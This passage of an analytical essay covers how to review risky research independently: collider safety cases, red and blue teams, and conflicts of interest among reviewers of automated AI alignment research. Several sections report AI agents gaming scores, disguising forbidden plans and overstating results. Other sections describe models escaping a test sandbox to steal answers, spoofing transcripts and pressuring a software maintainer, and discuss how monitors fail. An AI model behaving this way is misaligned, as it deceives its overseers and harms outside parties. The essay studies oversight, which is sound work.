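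The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that the report has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The sum is:

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so lowering the published figure further would hardly change the result.

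One in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance of a flaw, and may be too low. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading titles. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on a simple calculation. The CERN theorists' argument about strangelets had around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

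Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into three kinds: a wrong theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the calculation. A reviewer's interest is most likely to matter when scientists build the model, because they must decide what to leave out. Someone who hopes for a particular answer may stop looking once they reach it, whether they are running the experiment or protesting against it. If wishful thinking made an unnoticed flaw ten times as likely in the example above, the risk would rise from about one in a million to one in 100,000.

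An estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. This answers the objection that uncertainty could make the true risk lower as well as higher, which is correct for an ordinary risk. Others point out that the argument about flawed arguments could itself be flawed. Ord and colleagues agree, but calculate that even if they had only a 10% chance of being right, the risk in the example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

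The most uncertain number is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A flaw in a proof of safety does not show that the experiment is dangerous. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety reviews. People could never have observed the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, using estimates of how fast planets had formed, they found a risk below one in a trillion a year, a tighter limit than the CERN theorists' original two in a billion.

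For the LHC, Ord and colleagues started from a limit of 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, which allows a risk of disaster of about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The formula doesn't supply that second probability, and they thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument. But a physicist could reply that there were other strong reasons to doubt that the LHC would make a stable black hole, and that those reasons would still hold if the argument about white dwarfs were mistaken.

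The formula also makes some proposed safety standards very hard to meet. Calogero would probably have approved a worthwhile experiment given a reliable guarantee that its risk was below one in a trillion a year. With a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in a billion to meet that standard. A single paper, however careful, could hardly establish that. Reviewers would need several arguments that did not depend on the same assumptions.

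### A second team to look for danger

Calogero wanted two groups of experts to review any experiment that might cause a catastrophe. A "blue team" would assess the risk as objectively as it could. A "red team" would try to prove that the experiment was dangerous, using sound scientific arguments. The blue team could then reply that the red team had relied on too many far-fetched assumptions, and the decision-makers would hear both sides. He saw the RHIC reviews as the work of blue teams only.

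Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, recommended a slightly different arrangement from Calogero's, in which one team argues for safety and the other looks for flaws. Kent's first team is more like a defence lawyer than Calogero's blue team, which is closer to a judge. Kent's version makes everyone's role clear, but nobody gives a balanced answer, so the decision-makers would need their own expert to assess the dispute.

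Both versions try to correct scientists' habit of ignoring ideas that have only a 1% chance of being right. The habit works well in ordinary research, because scientists would get little done if they investigated every such idea. Kent argues that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the question is whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. A red team would give someone a reason to spend months on ideas that would normally be a poor use of a scientist's time.

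Kent wrote his paper as a volunteer red team of one and found weaknesses in two safety arguments. The RHIC panel had written that only a "bizarre" assumption about strangelets' speeds would make the evidence from the Moon useless. Kent pointed out that the evidence would also fail if dangerous strangelets came only from collisions between gold nuclei, whatever the strangelets' speed. He also noted that the CERN theorists' limit on the risk depended heavily on their guess about how fast a strangelet could hit hydrogen in space without breaking up.

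Kent also found a danger that both groups had dismissed. They had said a positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would repel nearby nuclei. Kent replied that gravity inside the Sun would overcome the repulsion, so a strangelet that got there might start a runaway reaction. A strangelet would be very unlikely to reach the Sun unless people sent it, but space agencies launch probes toward it, and engineers might reuse parts from a collider's detectors in one. He thought the risk was small but worth handling carefully.

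Critics could use the same example to argue that a red team will always find some possible disaster. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, so a rule that gave weight to every imaginable disaster would seem to forbid everything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls this objection "Pascal's mugging" and answers that it hardly applies to AI, where people claim that the chance of disaster is far from tiny. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems equally likely to do so. A red team should therefore have to describe how the disaster would happen, as Kent did, so that the blue team can attack each step.

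A red team's conclusion can be as predictable as Carl's. If its job is to say "dangerous", that verdict is no evidence of danger. The team is useful because it finds specific flaws that others can examine. If a capable team searches hard and finds nothing serious, that is also useful evidence. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the safety argument has a serious flaw, and the team would find such a flaw 70% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to about three in 10,000.

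That is a modest improvement. Ord and colleagues hope that independent replication, separate theories and opposing teams could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. To achieve a thousandfold reduction alone, a red team could miss no more than one serious flaw in a thousand. Few teams could do that, especially if they trained in the same field as the blue team and accepted the same theories.

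A good red team also takes time and money, and it may delay useful research. Kent accepted that stricter standards might prevent some interesting experiments, but thought that nobody could reasonably insist on doing every one. He suggested that more theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious trial programme, could have greatly lowered the upper bound on the risk at RHIC before the full experiment began.

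Calogero said he would be disturbed if a laboratory spent less than a few per cent of an experiment's budget on studying its risks. For a $500 million collider, 3% would be $15 million. Brookhaven instead asked four physicists for a report and received it in less than three months. Calogero admitted that, as a theorist, he might be biased in favour of paying for theoretical work. A few per cent seems excessive if a short calculation can settle the matter, but it is a small price if the alternative is discovering a serious flaw after the machine has started.

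A red team can also lack independence. A laboratory could choose timid critics, give them too little time or keep their report private. Even capable members might hold back if they hoped to work with the blue team afterwards. Osterholm's complaint about the witnesses at the bird flu meeting suggests how much the organisers' choices can matter. As Calogero understood it, the planners of a nuclear power plant usually organise the blue team, and the authorities that license its construction organise the red one. The colliders had no separate licensing authority, so a laboratory that wanted a red team would have had to appoint its own critics or ask an outside body to appoint them.

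## Who can review automated alignment research, and what they stand to gain

A laboratory that wanted outside critics for its collider could find physicists at universities, even if many of them hoped to use the machine. An AI company may have a harder search. The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. To judge automated alignment research, a reviewer needs rare skill and access to unreleased models.
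2. Only people at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have both.
3. Those people stand to gain or lose money, careers or cherished projects depending on the verdict.
4. No qualified reviewer is therefore independent.

These premises hold for some alignment research but not all. Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, published in August 2026, contains both kinds.

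### Ten failures and a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran five Claude Opus 4.8 agents in parallel on each of the ten failures for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and used it to train a small, freely downloadable model for about half an hour. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks and posted the score where the other agents could see it.

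The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. The researchers also held out another benchmark, whose content the agents knew nothing about, to see whether an improvement carried over to unfamiliar tests.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a true answer to agree with the user | False premises, with repeated pushback |
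| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | An unfamiliar family of tricks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | Under pressure, contradicts what it otherwise gives as true | New incentives to deceive |
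| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | Checking summaries against sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under European privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Games that set rewards against ethics |
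| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training had closed:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 70% on a benchmark has closed a quarter of its gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which is zero if the score on even one benchmark fails to improve.

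The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that generates conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and found less of that behaviour in almost every comparison. Some of the gains were modest; for example, the best method for sycophancy closed 26% of the gap.

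The comparison with human researchers gets more attention than it deserves. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

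But the human researchers had to submit their plans without testing them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best, which also favours lucky scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks for damage to the model's general abilities, which is unsurprising for untested first drafts. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea used the same core mechanism. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the humans' disadvantage and say they do not treat this as a direct comparison, but the summary at the top of their paper omits this caveat.

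### Who designed, paid for and checked the study

The three researchers did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, through which the company funds and mentors researchers. Wen and Kirchner had also co-written Anthropic's earlier study of automated researchers. The team chose the failures, the benchmarks and the standard of success. It recruited the human researchers through a contractor, Surge AI, at $150 an hour. Anthropic published the results on its own blog.

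The acknowledgements list ten people who gave feedback, including Aleksandr Bowkis of the UK's AI Security Institute, the lead author of the warning that automated alignment is harder than people think. Consulting a prominent sceptic is a good sign, but the acknowledgement does not mean he checked the experiments or agreed with the conclusions.

Claude models did most of the routine checking. Before an agent could train anything, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the agent's code for use of benchmark data or answers copied from a stronger model. A second monitor compared the code with the written description. After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the agents' transcripts for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. In the Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and judged the replies.

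The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. One agent, planning to include banned material, reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the 39 became a method that the team reported.

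A Claude monitor has no financial or career conflict of interest, but it may share biases with the Claude agents it reviews. It may accept an excuse that seemed plausible to the agent, in which case 39 is an undercount. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring. But some safeguards did not depend on Claude's judgment. File permissions kept the agents away from the held-out data, and fixed rules scored some of the benchmarks.

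### What an outsider could check

The team released its code and benchmarks, and anyone can download the small models. Retraining the ten reported methods would take about five hours on one high-end graphics processor. Repeating the whole search for one failure would cost more. At the team's figure of $4 per agent per hour, five agents working for 48 hours would use at most $960 of Claude, plus the cost of the processors. A university group could also choose its own benchmarks and use another company's model as the judge. That would be a better test than an exact repetition, because the results would not depend on the original team's choice of benchmarks and judge.

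Careful readers can find weaknesses without running any experiments. Chen and colleagues conclude that their methods work "while preserving general capabilities". They had rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But their appendix shows that all ten chosen methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These five passed the check because it used only 200 questions, too few to reliably distinguish a drop of that size from chance.

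One such drop might well be chance, but if training had no effect and the ten results were independent, the probability of all ten falling would be about one in a thousand. Chen and colleagues say in the appendix that their check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged", which is more accurate than their conclusion. An outsider can notice this difference without access to Anthropic.

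Outsiders cannot repeat the last experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model it started from. The team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the experiment closest to the plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next.

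### When no benchmark gives the answer

Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for safety, reasoning that they could judge what worked by an objective benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "crisp" because experts reliably agree on the right answer. They worry more about "fuzzy" tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a small model's honesty score implies about a much more capable one.

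A precise score can still depend on a judgment call. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues let agents train against only one prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second and −12% on a third, where the model had become worse. A team with only the first benchmark would have reported success. Someone had to judge that three to five benchmarks were enough, and benchmark scores can't confirm that judgment.

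Reviewers may also overlook mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. They suspect that models could detect much subtler clues that no human reviewer would think to look for.

Two groups outside the frontier labs have tried to judge more open-ended automated research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question, relevant to alignment, was whether researchers can split a model's "persona" into separate traits and adjust each by changing the model itself. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' work.

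The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, but they gave up on promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One tried a few ways of detecting when a model's accuracy had dropped, failed, and concluded that a whole class of methods could not work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "a huge leap". David Africa of the AI Security Institute found the other agent's choices of method "bizarre".

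These reviewers had a stake in the outcome because they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. But some of the papers' faults were objective, such as exceeding the conference's page limit, which both did. The agents' own AI reviewer also never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. This is only weak support for the human reviewers' verdict, because without a good paper for comparison, nobody could tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad work or rejected everything.

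*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which staff at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. Neither model had seen the paper. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

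Both models reported better results than their work justified, because they had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from chance variation. Anthropic's monitors caught this trick more often than any other. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" while it worked, but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. The write-ups also made old ideas look new. The finished reports alone would have misled a reviewer, but Epoch's staff found the problem by reading the transcripts and checking each result.

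Agents do not always behave this way, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in theirs. Both studies tested models that the labs have since replaced. But the studies show that people outside frontier labs can judge open-ended AI research if they have the full record and enough time.

### How rare the skill is

Headcounts are a poor guide to how many people could do such reviews. By one rough estimate from late 2025, more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff were working on training models to behave better, mostly at the AI companies. That figure includes much of the ordinary work of preparing models for customers, and few of those people may be able to judge a claim about scheming. It also leaves out many alignment researchers who work on other problems at universities, nonprofits and government institutes, so it can't be used to work out the labs' share of the field.

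The studies themselves are better evidence that some skilled reviewers work outside frontier labs. Nguyen and Africa worked for a university and a government institute. Chen and colleagues contrast their 28 human researchers with frontier-lab staff, who they think might have had more time, resources and incentive to produce strong ideas. If those 28 people can propose a fix for deception, they can probably also identify flaws in someone else's. At $150 an hour, a day's work from all of them would cost about $34,000.

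Qualified reviewers are even scarcer for any particular question. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, because each needed reviewers who already knew the exact problem and could spend days on it. Ordinary peer review demands less of reviewers but is much less reliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

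The work is also becoming harder to judge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly improving at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. If agents produce hundreds of studies a week, even the labs will have too few people to read them closely.

### Access by permission

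Lab staff are not the only people who can examine unreleased models. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the labs that test their models or check their safety claims, can too. One of them, METR, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In October 2025 it published a review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

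Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw text of the model's reasoning, and answered questions about its safety claims. METR's staff found that Sol cheated on their software tasks more often than any public model they had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Sol cheated so often that its score depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the cheating.

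METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published, as METR states at the top of its summary. None of the collider critics needed a laboratory's permission to publish. OpenAI evidently did not block all bad news, since the summary includes the unflattering finding about cheating, but readers cannot know whether METR softened or omitted anything to get approval.

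A lab can also limit outside testing without refusing access. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons, but the restriction also prevented outsiders from measuring that ability. Kirgis and colleagues were still seeking access to an unrestricted version when they published.

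The second premise should therefore be limited to research on unreleased models, which only the lab's staff and the outsiders it chooses to admit can review. This is a serious problem for independence of appointment, but it does not apply to most of the experiments in the Anthropic study, which used public models.

### What lab staff stand to gain

Employees of frontier labs often receive part of their pay as shares in the company or rights to shares. Suppose a reviewer's holding is worth $2 million, and a finding that a new model is unsafe would delay its release and lower the share price by 10%. An honest objection would cost the reviewer $200,000. Few of the physicists who reviewed the colliders are likely to have had anything comparable at stake.

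Critics have asked why people who assess the safety of their employer's models accept equity at all. Some staff reply that if a lab paid its safety researchers less, it would lose good ones to better-paid work on making models more capable. This is a fair argument against cutting their pay, but a weaker one against replacing equity with cash for the few who make the final safety judgments, since a lab could pay them just as much. Many employees also own shares in other technology companies, so they would still have a financial interest in the AI industry if they sold their stake in one lab.

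Employees who review their own company's research have a career interest in the outcome even if they hold no equity. Their promotion depends on managers who want the model released, and they may work alongside the people whose research they are reviewing. Some career incentives favour finding problems, because a safety researcher can build a reputation by discovering a dangerous flaw. But a flaw in the company's method of automating alignment could undermine years of colleagues' work, and perhaps the reviewer's own.

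Competition adds to the pressure on reviewers. A lab that trusts automated research sooner can move faster than its rivals, and a reviewer who asks for another month of checks may be blamed for losing the lead. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but did not mention this in the 81-page document on Sol's safety and abilities.

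Staff at a rival lab are employed independently and might enjoy finding fault. But if their own company is automating alignment research by similar methods, a general finding that such research can't be trusted would hurt them too, which gives them the same conflict of interest as a physicist with experiments at two colliders.

Belief in the lab's mission can influence people who care little about money. Someone may have joined a company because they expect powerful AI to arrive soon and want a careful developer to build it first. To that person, a delay may seem dangerous because it could let a less careful company take the lead. If they have given years to the company because of this belief, they have a cherished project to lose, which gives them a stake that the opinion alone would not. Such a reviewer could approve a doubtful model for unselfish reasons, and would probably find it harder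 to recognise the bias than someone thinking about their shares.

### What outside reviewers stand to gain

Third-party evaluators have ties of their own, though usually weaker ones. Barnes, who founded METR, writes that it has never accepted payment from a frontier lab for running an evaluation. METR also refuses donations made by lab employees or at their direction. These rules remove the most obvious financial conflicts, but METR does accept free model access and usage, including for its own research and engineering, which a lab could withdraw without explanation.

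METR also hires from the same small group of people as the labs because, as Barnes explains, it needs staff who understand how the newest models are trained. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason not to offend it, and one who used to work there may still own its shares. A ban on donations does not address either problem. METR has a separate conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose, in the assessments concerned, any conflicts it cannot remove. But its confidentiality policy covers its relationships with labs and its funding as well as technical secrets, according to METR (2026), so the public may not learn about every tie.

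Donors can also have holdings in the labs. Epoch AI names everyone who has given it $70,000 or more, including Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker that gave $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences also paid for the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Whatever they own now, the groups they support later published poor results for Anthropic's models. OpenAI supplied free credits for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kirgis and colleagues found that the model failed in much the same ways as Claude.

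Other outsiders have reasons to be too harsh. An academic may not want an agent to succeed if it could do their work for $4 an hour. An organisation that raises money by warning about AI would find it awkward to report that a lab had solved a major problem. Even a government institute may want to show that it is still needed.

These opposing interests are an advantage the collider panels lacked. All four members of the RHIC panel wanted the machine to run, whereas a panel with a METR evaluator, a sceptical academic and a researcher from a rival lab would be less likely to make the same mistake for the same reason. But when the work involves an unreleased model, the lab can still decide which of them get access.

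## What independence can mean when the reviewers work at the labs

A lab that controls access to its models can still give up some control over the people who review them. The table compares six arrangements by how much of each kind of independence they usually provide. Labs and governments have tried some of these arrangements, while others are still mostly proposals.

| Reviewers | Appointment | Employment | Funder | Profession |
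|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a rival lab | Weak: the two labs agree to the exchange | Yes | Partly: the rival pays them, but the lab controls access | No |
| Third-party evaluator | Weak: the lab invites it | Yes | Partly: often unpaid, but the lab controls access and redactions | Rarely |
| Government institute | Yes | Yes | Partly: public money, but labs grant access voluntarily | Rarely |
| AI reviewer | Only if an outsider picks the model | Only if another company made the model | Only if an outsider runs it | Does not apply |
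| Lab employee on secondment | Possible | No | Possible | No |
| Lay panel | Yes, if a public body appoints it | Yes | Yes, if it has its own money and staff | Yes |

### Rival labs

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, and they refused to answer up to 70% of the time in hallucination tests. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

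Each lab had a commercial reason to find fault with the other, and each published unflattering results. But a rival's tests can still miss weaknesses for technical reasons. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had developed by attacking particular models. Claude may have had other weaknesses that those conversations could not expose, and OpenAI warned readers against sweeping comparisons.

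The exchange covered only models the public could already use. A lab is unlikely to show a competitor the unreleased models and training methods that matter most in automated alignment research. Neither lab found serious misalignment in the other's models. Both may well have been right, but rivals have little reason to look for a flaw they share.

### Third-party evaluators

Anthropic has let METR review several of its risk reports. The first, from October 2025, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR. For its review, METR received the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, and interviewed key employees.

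METR's next review of this kind to cover automated research shows what an outsider can catch. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research and development, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that an employee who chose this answer might have thought the chance was 1% or 49%.

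Five of the 16 first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR also thought that such follow-ups could push people towards safer answers, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries Anthropic provided.

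METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. METR's own confidence came partly from its tests of Opus 4.6 and partly from months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Reviewers of an unreleased model would not have evidence from public use.

Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed this review, but it did neither. It had the same powers over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and again made no redactions. But these three METR reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight.

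In November METR published an assessment based on much deeper access, but readers could see much less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

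METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but it also reached the uncomfortable conclusion for Anthropic that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust, as the NSABB's members did with their security briefing. But METR's staff, unlike the NSABB's members, had at least seen the evidence themselves.

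Evaluators have also investigated after something went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. METR sent investigators to OpenAI for six days and took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Epoch AI's staff had caught misleading write-ups by reading agents' transcripts, but that method fails if agents can fake the transcripts.

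Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the lab to invite it back. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that assessors may soften criticism to keep access to future models. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, expects its members to keep deciding when to engage outside assessors and how deeply (*Third-Party Assessments*, 2025).

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could make some of these appointments. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and it can request an external review of the risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

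### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded and chooses its own staff, so it has more independence of appointment than an evaluator invited by a lab. Brundage and colleagues put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at over 100, several times as many people as METR had. Like an invited evaluator, though, the institute depends on labs to grant access voluntarily.

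In July 2026 the institute had to investigate an incident that happened during its own testing. It was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

Both organisations published investigations in October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes replaying the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their restraint may not carry over to real situations.

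The institute had run a test that reached a member of the public, which gave it a reason to emphasise the model's behaviour. Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the conditions of the test, because it had trained the model. It nevertheless called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). That judgment is more credible because it went against the company's interest.

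Two investigators with opposed interests were better than one. But both had an interest in continuing such tests, and neither was well placed to judge whether the other's mistakes excused its own. A body with no part in the test could have examined the decisions of both.

### AI reviewers

Labs already use AI models to check more research than their staff could read, but models may favour work like their own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to score summaries of news articles. The models tended to rate their own summaries above those by other models or people, even when human judges thought they were equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more.

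Using a different company's model as the judge removes only part of this problem. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for differences in ability. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

An AI judge can also be wrong about an unfamiliar model. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude seemed to do worse than o3, but the two were about equal once OpenAI's staff accounted for the automatic grader's errors. Reviewers can use AI to search thousands of transcripts, but people need to check a random sample, including those in which the AI found nothing wrong.

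### Secondments and lay panels

Lab employees know things about their lab's models that outsiders would need months to learn. A lab could lend some of them to an outside body for a year, with their salaries and jobs guaranteed. The body would assign their work, and their managers at the lab would not be allowed to ask about it.

In the nearest examples, the reviewers came from outside the labs. In October 2026 a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to METR's *Updates*. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. Outsiders can evidently learn enough in three weeks to find some faults that the staff missed.

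A job guarantee protects a seconded employee from dismissal, but the employee may still hope for promotion, fear losing friends, or own shares that the verdict could affect. The outside body could fix a price for the shares before the review begins, so that the employee would receive the same amount whatever the verdict. Even then, someone who plans to return to a lab should explain its work to the panel and help run tests, but not vote.

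Lay panels have the opposite strengths. A panel like the Cambridge residents' board could hear a lab's researchers and a team of paid critics argue over an alignment result, but it would have trouble noticing a technical problem that both sides had missed. It would be better at deciding how much remaining risk the public should accept.

### Rules for conflicts that nobody can avoid

Governments have long needed advisers whose expertise comes with conflicts of interest. American law makes it a crime for advisers like the NSABB's members to take part in official matters that affect their own finances. The official who appoints an advisory committee member can waive the ban by certifying in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. When the FDA grants a waiver for one of its drug committees, it must normally publish its reasons and the nature and size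 of the member's financial interest before the meeting.

Congress set a different test for committees that the National Academies convene to advise the government. A person with a relevant conflict may serve only if the Academies decide that the conflict is unavoidable and promptly disclose it publicly. The Academies also publish the names of proposed members and invite comments, so outsiders can suggest someone without the conflict.

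The European Union's AI Act is stricter about employment. It created a scientific panel that can warn EU officials about dangerous general-purpose models. The panel's experts must publish a declaration of their interests and be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, which would exclude everyone who works at a frontier lab. The EU can work with this rule because panel members who lack inside knowledge can still ask labs' staff questions.

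Each approach has a weakness. An American official who wants a committee to meet next month has a reason to judge a conflicted expert indispensable. The Academies could call a conflict unavoidable after a short search among the usual candidates. The European rule excludes employees but may allow an academic who hopes to join a lab next year. A body appointing AI reviewers could reduce the first two problems by publishing whom else it approached and why they could not serve.

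A waiver can also be partial, allowing someone with shares in a lab to explain a training method to the panel but not to write the conclusions or vote.

### Terms for an audit

Brundage and colleagues apply similar ideas to outside audits of AI companies. They want audits to cover a company's practices as a whole, including the models it uses only internally. Their main terms for independence are:

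- Lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company under audit. Other members of the team disclose theirs.
- An audit firm does not depend heavily on one client. Other industries often draw the line at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, though the authors think AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier labs.
- Auditors' pay does not depend on what they find.
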